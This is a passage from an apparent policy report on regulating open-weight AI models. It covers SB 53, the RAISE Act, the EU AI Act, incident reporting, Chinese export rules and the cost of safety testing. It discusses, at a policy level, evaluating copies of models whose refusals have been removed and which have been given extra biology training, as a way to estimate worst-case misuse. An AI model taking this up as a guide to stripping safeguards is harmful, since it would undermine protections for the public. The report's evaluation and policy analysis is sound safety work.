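| Where the safety report goes | AI Office, under the Code of Practice | The public |
| Who chooses the tests | The developer, within the standards in the Act and the Code | The developer, which must publish its approach |

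SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and any part that outside evaluators played. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts as deployment.

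SB 53 does not require developers to test a modified copy of a model. A developer could promise only to measure the released model's refusals, keep that promise and comply with this part of the law. Readers could at least see from the public framework how little the developer had promised. Developers may also remove details from the published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident. It excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion resembles the internet-only comparison in an uplift trial, but its scope is debatable because a model may help a novice mainly by finding and explaining public facts.

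Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty is weaker for open models because a developer may learn of an incident involving a private copy only from the police or the news.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, having agreed with the legislature on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. A developer that operates in both states could largely use the same safety documents.

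### Reaching developers in other countries

The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative inside it, though developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 likewise does not limit its definition of a developer to companies based in the state, and it allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

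Such penalties give a foreign developer much less reason to comply if it has no customers or assets in the jurisdiction. Regulators can instead put pressure on hosting companies and download sites. Tse and colleagues regard these platforms as the natural place to check users once a developer has given up control, but note that copies uploaded under new names do not reliably keep the original restrictions.

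A developer's own government may have more influence than foreign governments. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, China proposed export controls shortly before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict tools that search for vulnerabilities. It addresses cyber misuse, but if the final rules treated publishing weights as an export, they could affect open models more directly than any law in Europe or America.

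### Whether small developers can bear the cost

Required testing costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, because much of the work is the same regardless of the developer's income. A worst-case test that cost $1 million, roughly the budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker, would add about a quarter to the estimated $4.2 million cost of training gpt-oss. It would add less than 1% to the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which would be roughly $140 million at the same chip speed and price. If every developer had to pay for the full test, some universities and start-ups would stop publishing models, and the largest companies would face less competition.

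The current thresholds remove much of this burden. On the same assumptions, reaching 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million in chip time alone, so few universities will train a model that the EU presumes to pose systemic risk. SB 53 also exempts companies with smaller revenues from its main duties, even though a small company can release a dangerous model, especially if it starts from someone else's weights.

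Under the EU law principle of proportionality, a public measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to its benefit. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) points out that regulators have no established method for deciding when requiring a particular AI evaluation meets this standard. The paper warns that they may then rely too much on their own judgement and end up with rules that protect too little or are too burdensome.

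In biology, the principle supports first testing a copy of the model with its refusals removed, because a refusal test on the released model is cheap but doesn't show what a capable attacker could do. A regulator could then require extensive biology training only if testing the modified copy leaves real doubt, for example because the model scored close to a danger threshold or because its developer relied on data filtering.

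Tse and colleagues propose a similar scale with three zones. In the green zone, a developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and a way to receive feedback. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. A model belongs in the green zone only if the risk from its modified versions is also acceptable, so a developer needs some evidence about those versions before placing a model there, unless the model is clearly too weak to matter.

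They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a hosted one, because nobody can monitor its use or restrict it to trusted people. This is reasonable when the score comes from the model as released. If the evaluators have already removed refusals and added biology training, lowering the threshold partly counts the same danger twice. A regulator could still set the threshold somewhat lower, since no one can withdraw the weights if the test missed something.

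Sharing the work would reduce the cost further. SecureBio ran its refusal test on 52 models from ten developers, so the developers did not each have to recruit biologists and write hazardous questions. A public institute could likewise test modified copies of many developers' models. Small developers would supply their weights before release, and the institute would run the expensive part of the evaluation. The public would also get a result that the developer had not produced itself. The institute would need enough staff to avoid long delays, and the authority to say publicly when a developer had ignored its findings.
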